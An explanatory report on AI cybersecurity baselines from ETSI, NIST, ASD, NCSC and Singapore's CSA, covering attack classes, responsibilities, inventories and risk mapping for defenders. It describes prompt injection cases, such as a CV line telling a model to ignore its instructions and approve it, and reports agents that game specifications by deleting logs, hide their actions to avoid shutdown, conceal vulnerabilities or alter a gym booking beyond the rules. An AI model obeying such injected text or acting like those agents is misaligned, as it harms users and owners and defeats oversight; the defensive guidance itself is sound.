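# Cybersecurity baselines for AI systems: what national toolkits ask of enterprises and users, and what they leave out

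## What is different about securing an AI system

Cybersecurity baselines for AI systems are minimum sets of security measures for organisations that build, buy or run artificial intelligence. Government agencies and standards bodies have published them since 2023, along with guides, checklists and certificates that help organisations meet them. An AI system is a model and the software, data, instructions and connections that put it to use. The system owner is the organisation that deploys the system and is accountable for it. The developer is whoever creates or adapts the model or the system, and one company may be both owner and developer.

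Much of securing an AI system is ordinary computer security, such as using strong passwords, patching servers and limiting access. But the model can fail in ways that conventional software does not, and attackers can cause those failures through its training data, its inputs and the tools it controls.

### The parts of a deployed system

One worked scenario in Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, prepared for the UK government, is a small retailer whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. The system is built around a large language model, which is a mathematical function with many numerical settings, called weights. Training on text fixes these weights. Given a stretch of text, the model then produces a likely continuation.

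A retailer's chatbot combines text from three sources into a single prompt for the model. The system prompt gives the retailer's standing instructions on tone and permitted topics. The customer supplies a question, and a search program picks out relevant passages from a retrieval store, which holds the catalogue and the returns policy. A memory may add notes from earlier conversations. The model's output can also contain a request to use a tool, such as the order database or an email account. The surrounding software carries out the request and puts the result into the next prompt. The whole system depends on hosting, which includes servers, networks and user accounts. A small retailer usually rents its model, so part of the hosting belongs to an outside supplier.

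A system is an AI agent if the loop between model and tools runs for many steps with little supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) wrote guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the guidance, some agents can also create sub-agents and hand them parts of the job.

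Other AI systems have far fewer parts. A fraud detector takes in a transaction and returns a score, with no system prompt or tools. Such predictive systems still made up most industrial uses of AI in March 2025, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### Where attacks enter

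Six classes of attack recur in the guidance. Poisoning and tampering usually happen before the system goes live, and the other four target a system in use.

- Data poisoning enters through the training data. An attacker plants or alters examples so that the model later misbehaves, either generally or only when a chosen trigger appears in the input.
- Tampered components arrive from suppliers. A downloaded model, a software library or a tool can carry hidden malicious behaviour, and ASD warns of attackers who publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones.
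- Prompt injection enters through the prompt, as text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text, and indirect when the text arrives in an email, a web page or a document in the retrieval store.
- Evasion enters through the input to a trained model. The attacker alters the input so that the model misjudges it, as when researchers modified stop signs and a vision model classed them as speed limit signs.
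- Model extraction works through the query interface. An attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct details of the model or build an imitation, which can then help in preparing other attacks.
- Inference about training data also works through queries. The attacker analyses the outputs to learn whether a particular record was in the training set, and if the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone gives away a diagnosis.

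AI systems are also open to older methods of attack. An intruder with a stolen administrator password can copy the model's weights without querying it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies, but a system owner has to deal with them as well as with attacks specific to AI. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partners, notes that advanced attackers often combine several methods in one operation.

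### Why ordinary defences fit badly

Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a vulnerable program runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the user's text as a command. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence that contains both the owner's instructions and any untrusted text, and it processes both in the same way. In his example, a recruitment system uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the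 CV for interview, and the model may comply. Developers can make the attack harder by labelling untrusted text or training the model to prioritise the owner's instructions, but neither measure creates a boundary that the software enforces.

A second difficulty is that a model's behaviour comes from training and is spread across its weights, so a programmer cannot look for a faulty line as in an ordinary program. Vassilev and colleagues observe that organisations may be unable to audit a model for hidden flaws the way they often can audit open-source code, and that poisoned behaviour can survive later safety training. Cryptographers can prove that some algorithms are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs currently exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use. Confidence in a defence therefore rests mostly on the attacks that people have already tried against it.

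An agent can also respond to identical prompts with different actions. ASD attributes this to chance in how models produce output, and to variation in the surrounding text in the prompt and in the agent's environment. This weakens the evidence a test provides. Suppose an injected instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who sends it a hundred times has about a 63% chance of at least one.

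Finally, a flaw in a model often has no patch. With ordinary software, the supplier corrects the code and the owner installs the update. Retraining a model may make one attack rarer while leaving its variants open. Filters that block known phrases work poorly because, as David C notes, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Detecting attacks as they happen is also difficult. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion, is equivalent to the hard problem of building a classifier that resists them. Some risk, called residual risk, therefore remains after all the controls are in place. David C concludes that if a system cannot tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. His argument is based on how models work rather than on measured attack rates. It gives good reason to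 doubt any claim that a product stops prompt injection, but it does not show how often attacks will succeed against a particular system.

The differences between AI and traditional software do not mean that AI needs a separate security discipline. The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), opens with these "distinct differences" yet classes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. ASD goes further, calling AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advising organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks. NSA recommends that one person be accountable for the security of both the AI system and the organisation as a whole.

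These positions are compatible. A system owner cannot make the model fully reliable, but can decide what it connects to. If the software around the retailer's chatbot lets it look up only the logged-in customer's orders, an injected instruction cannot make it fetch other customers' orders through that connection, however the model responds. This is least privilege, the old rule of giving a user or program only the access its task needs. It matters more when anyone who can put text in front of a component could manipulate it.

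### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

People use "AI security" for three problems. Someone may attack an AI system, someone may use AI to attack something else, or an AI system may cause harm without an attacker. Different people have to act in each case.

In a deepfake scam, an accounts clerk gets a call in the cloned voice of the finance director and transfers money to a criminal. The attack is made with AI, but the victim company may own no AI system. A rule that staff call the director back on a known number might have prevented the transfer, while securing a chatbot would not have. Sotiropoulos puts misuse of AI outside the scope of his guide, but notes that measures such as access control and rate limiting can reduce it. If the criminal faked the voice by getting around the safeguards of the company that runs the voice generator, however, Vassilev and colleagues would count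 that step as an attack on the generator.

An attacker can target an AI system by sending an email with hidden instructions for an AI assistant to process. This is called indirect prompt injection. ASD describes a phishing email whose text leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. This is not data poisoning, even if people call the email "poisoned", because the model is not trained on the message. The assistant's owner has to limit what it can do after processing a stranger's text, whether the attacker wrote that text by hand or with a chatbot.

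The agent that deletes logs is harder to classify. An agent might need to install an update, find the disk full, and erase the security logs to make room. It would have completed its task in a way its owner would have forbidden, which is close to what ASD calls specification gaming. ASD's own example is an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates to avoid restarts. The same guidance also describes a malicious insider who asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. The damage is the same in both log-deletion cases, although only the second has an attacker. An investigator may struggle to tell them apart because the missing logs are part of the evidence.

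Accidents of this kind already happen. In August 2026, ASD (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker from their taxonomy, but ASD includes them. An owner who lists risks from attack taxonomies alone will therefore miss the gym case. Some controls cover both kinds of failure, though. ASD recommends running agents without write access to logs, which would stop both the insider's request and the improvised disk clean-up.

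### Baseline, toolkit, standard and certificate

A baseline is the minimum set of security measures, called controls, that every organisation in scope should have. Controls can be technical or organisational. Baselines existed long before the current interest in AI. For example, NSA ties its advice to the US Cybersecurity Performance Goals, "a minimum set of practices and protections" for organisations of every kind.

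A toolkit is practical material, such as guides, templates, checklists and exercises, that helps an organisation reach a baseline. The guide by Sotiropoulos, for example, works through the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice scenario by scenario and leaves readers free to meet the Code's provisions in other ways.

A standard is a document that a recognised body adopts through a formal procedure, and in which "shall" always marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A standard can contain a baseline, as ETSI's does. The adoption of ETSI's standard also required national standards bodies to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard of their own by 30 September 2026.

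A certificate is an assessor's statement that an organisation or product has met specified requirements. The assessor needs an agreed way of checking them, which ETSI sets out in a separate document, TS 104 216. An organisation can therefore follow a toolkit closely without holding a certificate.

### The main documents by date

- 2023: the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish *Guidelines for secure AI system development*.
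- April 2024: NSA and partners extend those guidelines for organisations that deploy AI systems developed by others.
- October 2024: Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issues guidelines and a companion guide for system owners, announced in CSA's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).
- January 2025: the UK government publishes its voluntary Code of Practice, the starting point for ETSI's work.
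- March 2025: NIST publishes the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.
- October 2025: CSA (2025) opens a public consultation on a draft addendum about AI agents.
- December 2025: ETSI adopts the European baseline standard.
- May 2026: CISA (2026) announces the joint agent guidance on the first of the month.
- June 2026: CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore agent addendum, appears on the 17th.

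## Choose the baseline that applies

No single baseline covers every organisation that uses AI. The right one depends on whether the organisation builds, adapts or only uses the system, whether the system can act by itself, and where the organisation's customers and regulators are. The agencies that write baselines disagree about whether AI should have its own, and each agency's position affects how much of the work an organisation may already have done.

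### The case for and against a separate baseline

ETSI justifies its European standard by saying that AI differs from traditional software. It lists data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, "model obfuscation" (which it does not define) and differences in how organisations manage data. The layout of the standard suggests another reason: several companies often share responsibility for one AI system. For example, a developer who cannot resolve a threat has to tell the system owner, who has to warn the users. A company's internal security policy cannot put that duty on a supplier, but a shared standard at least gives both sides a text to write into their contract.

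ASD and its partners say that AI systems face many of the same threats as other IT because they run on software and hardware and communicate over networks. ASD adds that AI risk becomes harder to separate from other risk as organisations build AI into more of their work. In one of its scenarios, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. If separate teams looked after AI and the finance systems, each might see only part of that attack. But ASD concedes that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are immature.

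A practical test is to see how much AI changes an existing catalogue of controls. NIST has begun to do this with SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It also publishes ready-made selections from the catalogue, including a baseline for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. An overlay adjusts one of these selections for a particular use. In January 2026, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, with eleven controls worked out as examples.

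Least privilege is already a control in the moderate baseline. NIST leaves the requirement unchanged and explains that it applies to machine accounts as well as people's. Organisations should consider giving separate identities to training pipelines, the services that run the model and monitoring agents. A company that already enforces least privilege can therefore extend the same rule to these new accounts.

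Impact analysis, the review that precedes a change to a system, is also in the moderate baseline. AI-specific advice adds more here, because NIST warns that a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. ETSI says that developers should log changes to system prompts. A firm with strict change control for its servers could still let anyone in marketing rewrite its chatbot's instructions, because nobody had thought to treat them as configuration.

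For data theft, the AI control differs greatly from the ordinary one. Conventional defences look for data leaving by a route it should not take, but an attacker can extract information about training data through a model's normal answers, which a network filter is unlikely to block. NIST's moderate baseline does not include the control against exfiltration, and the outline extends that control to cover leaks through ordinary use of the application.

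ETSI's rule on public training data is even further from ordinary practice. Developers have to record where they got the data and how the model uses it, because poisoning is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all. The nearest equivalent is a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. But the effects of a bad page are harder to remove than a bad component, because the model keeps what it learned from the page until someone retrains or replaces the model.

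NIST does not change the requirements in any of its eleven examples. It adds explanation to all of them and, for vulnerability scanning, suggests when to scan. This supports ASD's view that existing frameworks can accommodate AI. However, six of the eleven are not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation that had met only that baseline would have missed them. The examples are weak evidence for either point, because NIST chose them to illustrate a format and asked reviewers whether the catalogue needs new controls.

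The outline also leaves out the hardest case, a language model that reads untrusted text. For predictive systems, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That is reasonable for a fraud detector whose inputs have a fixed format, but it would work badly for a chatbot because, as David C argued, the model does not separate instructions from data.

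An organisation therefore needs an ordinary baseline first and an AI-specific layer on top. The European standard would be a poor substitute for the ordinary baseline because none of its 72 provisions requires or recommends multi-factor authentication, and several assume that a security programme already exists. One, for example, adds AI content to staff security training. ASD's approach has the opposite weakness, because a security team told to use its existing framework may not know which parts to reinterpret for AI.

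### NIST's additions to existing frameworks

NIST is trying to supply that new reading at two levels of detail. The broader one builds on its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary document that sorts the outcomes of a security programme under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets priorities among those outcomes for organisations affected by AI and adds considerations to each. It does so from three angles, called Secure (protecting the organisation's own AI systems), Defend (using AI in cyber defence) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI).

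The profile, NIST IR 8596, applies to nearly every organisation, because it is for any that develops, buys or uses AI, or wants to defend itself against attackers who use it. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined, and their examples range from large language models to search engines and rule-based expert systems. They limit the profile to cybersecurity, assume that readers already have a cybersecurity programme, and say that the profile does not replace existing frameworks.

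The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST took comments on it until 30 January 2026. At a workshop that month, participants raised the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms, according to NIST. Three more working sessions followed in April and May. In November 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". An organisation can already use the draft to structure its planning, but it would be unwise to promise a customer that it will conform to a text that may change.

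The overlays are more concrete because they pick out individual controls and explain how to apply them. The concept paper behind them, quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), accepts both sides of the dispute. It describes AI's risks as "distinct from traditional software" and treats "familiar SP 800-53 controls" as a foundation for organisations to adapt. NIST says the overlays are optional.

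NIST plans an overview volume and four overlay volumes, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents, in that order. In its January outline, NIST aimed to release public drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume in mid-2026 and, if resources allow, to complete the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), had nothing newer than the outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. Because the volume on agents comes last, organisations already deploying agents have to look elsewhere.

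The page's title reflects an executive order of 29 September 2026, which has US agencies write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, and the overlays project is now abbreviated COSIS instead of COSAiS. Earlier NIST documents keep their old wording, so anyone looking for the latest drafts has to search under both names. The scope has not changed, so NIST's "SI" includes systems such as a model that predicts when a pump will fail, although most writing on AI uses "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability.

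NIST takes a position close to ASD's in its general advice on managing technology risk, but addresses executives rather than security teams. A draft announced in *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists super intelligence as one discipline among several, alongside privacy, supply chains and the Internet of Things. The aim is for executives to compare all these risks in the same financial and reputational terms.

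### The European standard and its roles

ETSI worked from the UK government's voluntary Code of Practice. It published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025, then adopted a revised text after a three-month approval procedure that began in September. The adopted text's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

A European standard does not bind anyone by itself either. Its "shall" provisions state what an organisation must do to claim conformity, and a law, a regulator or a customer's contract can make them obligatory. The ETSI standard covers AI models and systems, including generative AI, but ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test systems purely for research and will never deploy them.

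ETSI groups the 13 principles into five phases and names the parties mainly responsible for each one except the tenth. In the table, "owner" means the organisation that ETSI calls the "System Operator".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of AI threats | Developer, owner, data custodian |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | Developer, owner |
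| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developer, owner |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developer, owner |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developer, owner, data custodian |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developer, owner |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developer, owner, data custodian |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developer |
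| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developer, owner |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and others affected | Not stated, but every provision names the owner |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations | Developer, owner |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | Developer, owner |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Developer, owner |

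ETSI's definition of the system owner (the "deployer" in EU law) includes contractors who install AI for a client, so a consultancy can have an owner's duties for a chatbot it never uses. A data custodian controls permissions for the data and protects its integrity. One system may have several custodians, because its data may come from both the deploying company and public databases. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.

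These roles depend on what an organisation does, so a company can take one on without noticing. A retailer that rents a model, writes its own system prompt and connects the model to its order database may think of itself as a customer. Under ETSI's definition it has arguably adapted a system, which would make it a developer too. The standard does not say how much adaptation is enough. This matters because the documentation duties in principle 8 fall mainly on developers. A company in this position should agree with its supplier, in writing, who will do what.

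End-users have almost no duties. Only one provision names them directly, and it requires them and the other three parties to protect sensitive data. Otherwise, under the standard, they receive information and support from the owner. ETSI also lists "affected entities", which it defines as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Developers and owners should help these entities after an incident, so ETSI presumably means those affected indirectly, such as someone whose details a chatbot leaks to a stranger.

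Under its principles, the ETSI standard cites *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023) from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and a 2023 framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also cites the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that the G7, which includes Japan and France, agreed in 2023. An organisation can conform to the standard without following these documents, because ETSI classes all its references as informative.

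### Guidance for system owners and for agents

Singapore's guidance is for a narrower audience of system owners, including those still deciding whether to adopt AI. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024) is closer to ASD's position on whether AI security is a separate discipline, since it calls for AI to be secure by design and by default, "as with all digital systems". Neither document is compulsory. The guidelines set out principles for each stage of a system's life, from planning to disposal, and the companion guide collects practical measures that owners "may consider".

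The June 2026 addendum extends both documents to agents, and owners need to read all three together. CSA finalised it after a public consultation that ended on 31 December 2025. It explains how to find the risks, for instance by mapping an agent's workflow and marking the points an attacker could exploit. It also gives controls for each stage of development and applies them to examples with different degrees of autonomy, including coding assistants, automated client onboarding and fraud detection.

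The joint agent guidance from ASD and its partners is for a wider audience of government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It focuses on agents built around large language models. The agencies describe five groups of risks, which arise from privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. They recommend practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and mark each set for developers, vendors or operators. An appendix lists the ordinary security measures an organisation should have in place before introducing any agent. The guidance has no legal force and carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice.

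The two documents differ most in how much they allow an agent to do. ASD says organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Client onboarding and fraud detection, two of CSA's worked examples, normally involve identity documents or financial records. A bank with offices in Sydney and Singapore could secure an onboarding agent by following CSA's example and still be acting against ASD's advice. In their introduction, the agencies note that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. An organisation that uses agents for more than low-risk tasks should record who accepted the risk and why, since it can't cite the joint guidance in support.

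### What each document leaves out

No document fully covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI and harm without an attacker, and the gaps fall in different places.

Singapore's documents cover only attacks on AI systems. The *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) address "the cybersecurity risks to AI systems" and exclude AI safety. The agent addendum also excludes AI safety, along with malware made with AI and deepfake scams. This narrow scope keeps the documents short and gives system owners a list they can act on.

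The Thwart angle of NIST's profile covers attacks that use AI, such as convincing malicious emails written with it. The profile starts from what a security team has to defend against, which includes such emails whether or not the company runs any AI. A company that chose its guidance only from AI security documents could overlook these attacks.

The joint agent guidance covers harmful behaviour with no attacker behind it. Besides agents that find shortcuts, ASD describes agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down, or that conceal vulnerabilities instead of reporting them. CSA would probably class much of this as AI safety. ASD has a good reason to include it, because the agent already has legitimate access and its owner must contain the damage whatever the cause. But including it makes the company's task wider and vaguer, because listing all the ways an agent might misread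 an instruction is harder than listing the people who might attack it.

The ETSI standard comes between them. Its second principle requires systems to withstand unexpected inputs and system failure as well as attacks. It has little on agents beyond limiting the permissions an AI system has on other systems. An owner of an autonomous agent who meets all 13 principles would still benefit from the more detailed advice in the joint guidance or the Singapore addendum.

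### The choice for three organisations

A 20-person accountancy firm whose staff use public chatbots in a web browser, for example, has not embedded a model in its own infrastructure. Under ETSI's definitions, its employees are therefore probably end-users, and most of the duties belong to the company that runs the chatbot. Working through all 13 principles would waste the firm's time. It first needs an ordinary security baseline, because a stolen email password threatens its clients more directly than model extraction does. In Singapore, the entry-level Cyber Essentials mark would suit the firm, as the mark has included clauses on AI since 2025.

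The firm should add to that baseline rules about which client information staff may type into a chatbot, in line with the one duty that ETSI gives to end-users. It should also prepare for scams made with AI, for which the Thwart part of NIST's draft is more useful than Singapore's guidance. If the firm connects the chatbot to its mailbox or client files, it has a system of its own to configure and permissions to limit, so it should treat itself as a system owner.

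An insurer that runs an assistant on its customers' records is the system owner and a data custodian. If its own programmers wrote the software around a rented model, it is likely to be a developer as well. The European standard is the best main baseline for this insurer because it divides the duties between the insurer and its suppliers and gives them a common text for their contract. Singapore's companion guide can supply practical measures. The insurer should build both into its existing security programme, as ASD advises, so that the people who control access to the customer database also control the assistant's access.

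The right baseline depends as much on what the assistant can do as on the data it can read. If it only retrieves a policy and drafts a reply for an employee to check, the general documents are probably enough. If it can change an address or issue a refund without approval, the insurer should apply the agent guidance too. A strict reading of the joint guidance would rule out that use, because customer records are sensitive. The insurer could have a person approve every change, or follow the Singapore addendum and accept more risk than ASD recommends. Requiring approval is safer while standards for agents are immature, but the insurer would give up some of the savings it hoped for.

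The third organisation is a manufacturer that trains a model on sensor readings to predict when its machines will fail. It is developer, system owner and data custodian at once, so the only ETSI duties it can pass to a supplier are those tied to components it buys. It should apply the standard before training begins, because recording where each batch of data came from is easy at the time but may be impossible later. ETSI's exemption for research does not apply to a company that intends to use the model, even while the model is still experimental.

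The manufacturer can find technical detail in NIST's overlay outline, which uses predictive maintenance as one of its two example workflows. NIST assumes that such an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, which is itself considerable work. If the manufacturer has not, it should do that first. It should also treat the outline's list of controls as provisional, because NIST describes it as incomplete. The joint agent guidance is relevant only if the manufacturer lets an agent built on a language model act on the predictions, for example by ordering parts or shutting down a production line.

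## List the AI systems in use and rate their risks

Before an organisation can apply a baseline to its AI systems, it needs an inventory of the AI tools in use and the data, accounts and connections that go with each. It can then decide which systems need a full risk assessment. A grammar checker may need only a line in the inventory, but the owner of an assistant that can spend money should map how the system works, list the attacks it faces and rate each risk.

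### What to record

ETSI requires developers, data custodians and system owners to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including how those assets depend on each other and connect. Its provision, 5.2.1-1, does not say which details to record. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025) is more specific, although CSA wrote it for organisations with little security expertise. It divides the AI entries among three inventories:

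- Tools (clause A.2.4). The software inventory must include every AI tool or service in use, free public ones as well as paid ones, and the date of approval. CSA recommends adding the publisher, version, business purpose and supplier's contact details, among other things.
- Data sets (clause A.3.4(a)). The inventory of business-critical data must show which data sets go into AI tools, which ones come out of key AI tools, and which tool is involved in each case.
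- Accounts (clause A.5.4(a)). The account inventory must include access to AI tools, both through logins and through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to call a service.

The AI wording applies only if the organisation includes AI security in the scope of its certificate. This wording comes from the March 2025 edition. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Certification for the Cyber Essentials Mark* dates the latest update to April 2026, so applicants should check the current text.

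CSA suggests listing licence keys, "including API keys", but an API key works like a password, and a spreadsheet of them would be very useful to an intruder. It is safer to record who is responsible for each key and where the organisation keeps it.

The three clauses also leave out what a tool can do. Suppose the retailer in Sotiropoulos's scenario moves on from its chatbot to an assistant that reads customers' emails, searches customer records and can issue refunds. An inventory that followed CSA's clauses would show that the assistant uses customer records and has an account with the payment provider. It might not show that the assistant can pay out money. ETSI's requirement to record connections helps here, and the retailer's entry could look like this:

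| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Customer email assistant, built on a rented language model |
| Purpose and person responsible | Answering customer service emails; head of customer service |
| Data in | Customers' emails, customer records, returns policy |
| Data out | Replies to customers, refund requests |
| Accounts | Mailbox account, database account, API keys for the model and the payment provider |
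| Connections | Mailbox (read and send), customer records (read), payment system (issue refunds) |

The retailer should also note whether its supplier may train models on the data. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a security framework from the US non-profit MITRE, requires owners to treat a model as sensitive if it changes after exposure to sensitive information.

### Finding tools that nobody approved

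Shadow AI is staff use of AI tools without the IT department's approval or oversight. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study with 48,000 respondents, in which 58% of employees said they regularly used AI tools for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%). In the same study, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

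Other surveys give very different figures for how many employees use AI at all. Gallup found that 41% of private-sector employees in the US used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, as Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. In a survey by the security company BlackFog, 86% used AI tools for work at least weekly, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American companies with more than 500 staff, which probably explains part of the gap. BlackFog also sells protection against data theft, so Gallup's figure is a better guide for an ordinary employer.

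Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed in May 2026 had used AI tools they found themselves for work. This use did not necessarily break a rule, because 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. Lenovo, which sells computers, asked about oversight instead. HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of the employees Lenovo surveyed used AI without IT oversight. That survey covered 6,000 full-time employees in twelve countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers.

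Fortune (2025) reported that MIT researchers found 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal tools. The study was based on interviews with 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. None of these surveys shows how many unapproved tools a particular employer has, but together they make it unlikely that the number is zero.

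Asking staff is the easiest way to find out which AI tools they use. Many will not answer honestly if they expect punishment, so it makes sense to promise that nobody will be punished for tools they declare by a set date. Line managers are worth asking separately, because they often know about tools that the people who keep the inventory don't. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 57% of employees who used shadow AI said their direct managers knew about it and supported it.

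The IT team can then check the answers against records:

- Expense claims and card statements show paid subscriptions but miss free tools.
- Web traffic logs show visits to AI services from company networks and devices, but not from an employee's own phone on a mobile connection.
- Lists of browser extensions and installed programs show tools that run on company computers. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents an open detector for one kind of these, agents built on language models.
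- The administration pages of email and file-sharing services show which outside applications employees have allowed into their work accounts.

A small company should start with the last of these. In BlackFog's survey, 51% said they had connected unapproved AI tools to other work systems, according to TechIntelPro. A chatbot in a browser receives only what someone pastes into it, while a tool with access to a mailbox may be able to read years of correspondence.

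CSA requires organisations to remove unauthorised software. But if they only remove an AI tool, staff may switch to another unapproved one, since 63% of BlackFog's respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if there was no approved option. The organisation should find out what staff used each tool for, offer an approved replacement, and set rules on what they may type into it.

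### AI features inside approved software

A supplier can add AI to a program that the organisation approved years ago. For example, the retailer's helpdesk software might start summarising customers' messages after an update. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists AI features embedded in business platforms among things that make AI use harder for organisations to see and audit. Surveys of shadow AI may also miss these features, because employees may not realise that a new button sends text to a model.

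The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) only partly covers these features. The inventory it requires must include "any usage" of AI tools, so the summariser belongs in it. But the approval process is for new hardware and software, and the helpdesk program has already been approved, so nothing in the process prompts another review. CSA recommends reviewing the inventory at least twice a year, which means a feature could run for six months before anyone noticed it. CSA also requires organisations to disable unused features, but they can only disable the ones they know about.

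ETSI comes closer by requiring developers and system owners to repeat their threat modelling when they add or change a setting or configuration option, at any stage of the system's life. Someone still has to notice the change. The retailer could add a column to its software inventory showing each product's AI features and whether they are on, and make one person responsible for reading suppliers' update notices. For important products, it could ask for a contract term requiring the supplier to give notice of new AI features and leave them off until the retailer agrees.

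### Map how the system works

The next step, for any system that handles sensitive data or can act, is to draw its workflow, as the Singapore agent addendum recommends for agents. The owner needs to mark two things at each step: the untrusted text that could influence the model, and what the system can reach. For the retailer's assistant, the result might be:

| Step | Untrusted text in play | What the system can reach |
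|---|---|---|
| 1. Software passes a new email to the model | The email and its attachments | The shared mailbox |
| 2. The model requests a search of customer records | The email | Every customer's record |
| 3. Software adds the results to the prompt | The email, and notes that customers wrote in their own records | Names, addresses, orders |
| 4. The model requests a refund | All of the above | The payment system |
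| 5. The model writes a reply and software sends it | All of the above | Any email address |

Untrusted text builds up because anything the model produces after reading an email may reflect the sender's instructions. In ordinary software, programmers follow untrusted input like this with a method called taint tracking.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the records come from the retailer's own database and look trustworthy, even though customers wrote some of the text in them. An attacker could put an instruction in an order's delivery notes, and the assistant might read it weeks later while handling an ordinary email.

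The right-hand column also shows where the design breaks the rule of least privilege, which ETSI requires. An assistant that answers one customer at a time doesn't need to search every customer's record. In this design, it reads text from strangers, can access private records and can send messages out, which is all an attacker needs to steal data by email.

### Use the checklists to list attacks

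Three public catalogues can help the owner use this map to list possible attacks. MITRE's ATLAS is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems. It covers the stages of an attack from reconnaissance to final effect. Kressel and colleagues explain that it draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by researchers and red teams (testers who act as attackers). NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats predictive and generative AI separately and sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes several lists, including a top ten for applications built on large language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition.

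The three catalogues overlap a great deal. All of them include prompt injection and data poisoning, so a retailer that copied every entry would rate the same risk several times under different names. It would do better to start with OWASP's top ten, which is short and covers whole applications. It could then use ATLAS to work out the steps an attacker would take to reach the payment system. NIST's taxonomy is more useful to an organisation that trains its own model, such as the manufacturer that predicts machine failures.

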